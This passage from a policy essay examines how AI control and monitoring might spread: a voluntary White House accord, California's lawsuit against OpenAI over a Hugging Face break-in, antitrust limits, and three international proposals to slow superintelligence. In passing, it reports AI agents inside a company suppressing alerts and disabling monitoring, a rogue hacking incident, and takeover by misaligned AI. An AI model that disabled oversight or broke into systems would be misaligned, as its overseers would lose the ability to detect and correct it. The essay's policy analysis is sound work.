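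Lau and colleagues also describe a proposal by a group of business leaders to let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. This power would be much stronger than any in the state laws, because the government could stop a developer that had declined control without waiting for it to break a promise. But the power would have to apply before public release to cover the danger from internal use.

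### A pledge and a lawsuit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It extends to Meta and xAI, which have disclosed little about control. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

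A company's public statements can still cause it legal trouble. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. He alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about safety. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and breaks the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

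The suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The American statutes impose no such legal duty to apply control. California also wants $2,500 per violation. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the break-in one of 80 known incidents. If a court counted each incident as a single violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. Bonta's demand that OpenAI give up any profits from the practices in question could cost it more.

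OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This limits how far the suit could spread control, because an order would bind only OpenAI, which already monitors much of its internal use. But a ruling that careless testing is a public nuisance could make other developers more careful, including any that had made no promises.

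The suit could also lead other companies to publish less, because Bonta cites as evidence OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This strengthens the case for compulsory reporting, since companies that have to disclose incidents can't gain an advantage by keeping quiet.

### What developers can do together

In Plan C, which doesn't depend on governments, a responsible company is in the lead and is willing to spend that lead on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a strategy for such a company, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. It describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, even if the company follows the plan.

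The leader can protect the world from its rivals by giving them its safety methods, but a company in a hard race will use only methods that don't slow it down much. In the earlier example, five developers each carry a 10 per cent risk. Suppose the largest slowdowns they will accept are 2, 5, 10, 15 and 30 per cent. If a safeguard slows development by 20 per cent and cuts a developer's risk to 1 per cent, only one developer would adopt it, leaving a total risk of 35 per cent. If a safeguard slows development by 5 per cent and cuts the risk only to 3 per cent, four would adopt it, and the total would fall to about 20 per cent. Reducing how much a safeguard slows development can therefore lower the total risk more than making the safeguard stronger.

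If rivals still refuse, the leader could push for regulation. It could also stop scaling up its models, let others overtake it, and put all its resources into safety research that it gives away. According to the proposal, a chief executive is very unlikely to accept this, but doing so would at least show governments that the company meant what it said about the danger.

The leader may make better use of its position by having its controlled AI systems develop ways for countries to check one another's data centres and search for secret projects. People can test much of this work, so it suits systems that may be misaligned. One company's use of control could then help governments move from Plan C to Plan A or B.

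#### Agreements and competition law

Several developers could also agree on common safeguards or a slower pace, as Amodei proposed in September. Competition law makes some of these agreements risky. The Sherman Act in the United States prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU has a similar rule. Competitors can usually share safety research, test methods and incident reports, as long as this doesn't help them coordinate prices or output. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier, because each company would hold back a better product on condition that its rivals did the same.

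A safety motive may not protect an agreement between AI companies from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The US Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, rejecting the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies could argue that their case is different because a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought their products, but they couldn't be sure of winning. EU law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers, which may leave slightly more room for an agreement on safety.

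Companies have safer ways to get a similar result. They can lobby together for binding rules, since American law generally protects joint lobbying, or each can adopt a safeguard on its own and hope that others follow. Congress could also exempt agreements on safety from competition law. The exemption would have to be narrow, because leading companies could use a broad one to shut out smaller rivals.

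A joint monitoring standard would extend control to more developers, while an agreement on pace would mainly slow development. Both would fail if a capable company that didn't sign could take the signatories' customers.

### Three international proposals

American laws and agreements have little effect on what a Chinese developer does inside its own laboratory. Three proposals are meant to address developers in every country.

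The first is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, which earlier published the forecast *AI 2027*, offers the new scenario as a recommendation. The second, drafted at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The third, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025, relies on countries deterring one another by threatening sabotage.

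| Proposal | What it restricts | How countries check | What happens to a country that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | All new training at first, then any research that the joint regulators reject | They declare their computing power, and companies publish their algorithms and give access to their models | It risks falling far behind, and a country that leaves the deal loses its new data centres |
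| Agreement to prevent premature superintelligence | Large-scale training and some research | An international body monitors chips and training | It faces limits on chips, sanctions and possibly the destruction of its data centres |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Any project that could let one country dominate the others | They spy on one another and make data centres more transparent | Rivals sabotage its project |

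#### AI 2040: Plan A

Plan A would slow development and spread the use of control. Training would stop while the two countries negotiated, then resume more slowly. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, so outsiders could see how a lab worked and object if it took too few precautions. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit as learning what is scary and then not doing it. But companies would keep their models' parameters secret, partly so that covert projects couldn't use them.

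Under the plan described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, putting each country's computers within easy reach of the other's army. If their deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from capturing them.

The main objection is that a deal's collapse could be more dangerous than having no deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while software progress was on hold. If computing power were the only limit on research, work that took a year in 2030 would take under four days with the 2033 supply and less than an hour with the 2040 supply. If developers raced after a collapse, their AI systems might become too capable for their monitors almost at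 once.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if countries can reliably check what the computers do, can count on destroying them as a last resort, and face enough danger from secret projects to justify moving quickly. The plan also assumes that any treaty will end eventually, so it would use the controlled growth in AI for safety research while the deal lasts. One contributor to the project prefers a version that limits computing power instead and lets algorithms improve, which he thinks could often gain 15 to 30 years. His version answers Forethought's objection better, although a breakthrough in algorithms might let people build dangerous systems on the computers they already had.

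A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, argues that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what computers were doing but has no real procedure for making decisions. If so, inspectors from two rival countries could disagree about whether the same safeguards were adequate, and it would be unclear who decides.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the United States could carry out such a plan. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts decide property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. The plan's defenders don't claim that it is likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* presents it partly as a minimum standard for judging politicians' alternatives.

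The people who wrote the plan give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it were adopted. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent without the plan, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption would reduce the overall risk by about 2 to 7 percentage points. Making adoption more likely would reduce the risk further, by 3.5 points for every 10 points added to the chance of adoption.

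#### The agreement to prevent premature superintelligence

The second proposal is to stop countries from training the most dangerous systems, so that nobody has to control them. Developers would still need safeguards for the models they already had. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on the institute's research, describes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training.

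A related draft treaty, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let countries make and own advanced chips without a protective response from other members, but only if they accepted monitoring. Its *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* adds that members could stop outsiders from renting their chips or using their AI models remotely. A country that refused to join could therefore lose some access to AI as well as face pressure from other governments.

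The strongest objection to a ban is that it may not last. *AI 2040* argues that even a well-run pause could plausibly collapse within about a decade and lead to another dangerous race. It also warns that someone might build superintelligence in secret, which becomes more likely the longer a pause goes on. Supporters of a ban can reply that ten years is still a long time compared with a company's lead of a few months, and that no safer way to build superintelligence exists yet. This reply is persuasive if people use the time well, but otherwise the next race could start with much the same safety methods and more computing power.

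Checking compliance is difficult too, because inspectors would have to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. Many of the technical tools for this are not ready, but inspections could often take their place, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Inspections are also politically difficult. In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the two sides couldn't agree on how much inspection was enough, so they left out underground tests, which required the most intrusive checks. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that those designing limits on AI should study this case. Governments could make a similar compromise by restricting large data centres, which are fairly easy to find, and leaving out research on algorithms.

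#### Deterrence by sabotage

The third proposal doesn't need a treaty. In Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a country that tried to dominate the others with AI would expect them to disable its project, perhaps by hacking it first and attacking its data centres if that failed. Under the proposal, governments would make clear in advance how a conflict could escalate, and would build data centres far from cities.

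This would slow the leader without requiring anyone to adopt control. It might even weaken control if developers hid their work so well that independent evaluators couldn't see it either. But a government might be less inclined to attack a project it could see was well contained, which would give developers a reason to adopt safeguards and show them to outsiders.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that countries would find it harder to see what their rivals were doing than the proposal acknowledges. Suppose a government watches ten foreign projects, one of which is a real attempt at dominance. If it has a 70 per cent chance of identifying the real one and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, it will average 0.7 correct alarms and 0.9 false ones. If it attacked after every alarm, more than half of its attacks would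 hit the wrong project.

The proposal calls for more transparent data centres so that governments have to guess less. That would help, but rivals would have to let one another see their most valuable technology. Deterrence by sabotage would then face some of the same problems as a treaty.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have so far agreed to discuss AI but not to limit it. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. In its statement the next day, Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

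An incident channel between two countries could be useful if AI agents from one broke into computers in the other, because the first country's government could explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. The channel wouldn't restrict training or allow data centre inspections, but if the two sides also discussed which safeguards had failed, the talks might spread control a little.

The US government has been tightening its limits on China's access to chips. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia later stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. On 16 November, the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. Some members of Congress want a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

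Such limits resemble Plan B, because they could give American developers a longer lead without China's agreement. They would slow Chinese developers but not persuade them to use control. They also wouldn't require American companies to spend the extra time on safety, even though a bigger lead makes it easier to be careful in the race model. *AI 2040* predicts that China's fear of falling behind will make it more willing to accept a deal. But if Congress made the ban permanent, Washington could no longer offer access to those chips in return for inspections.
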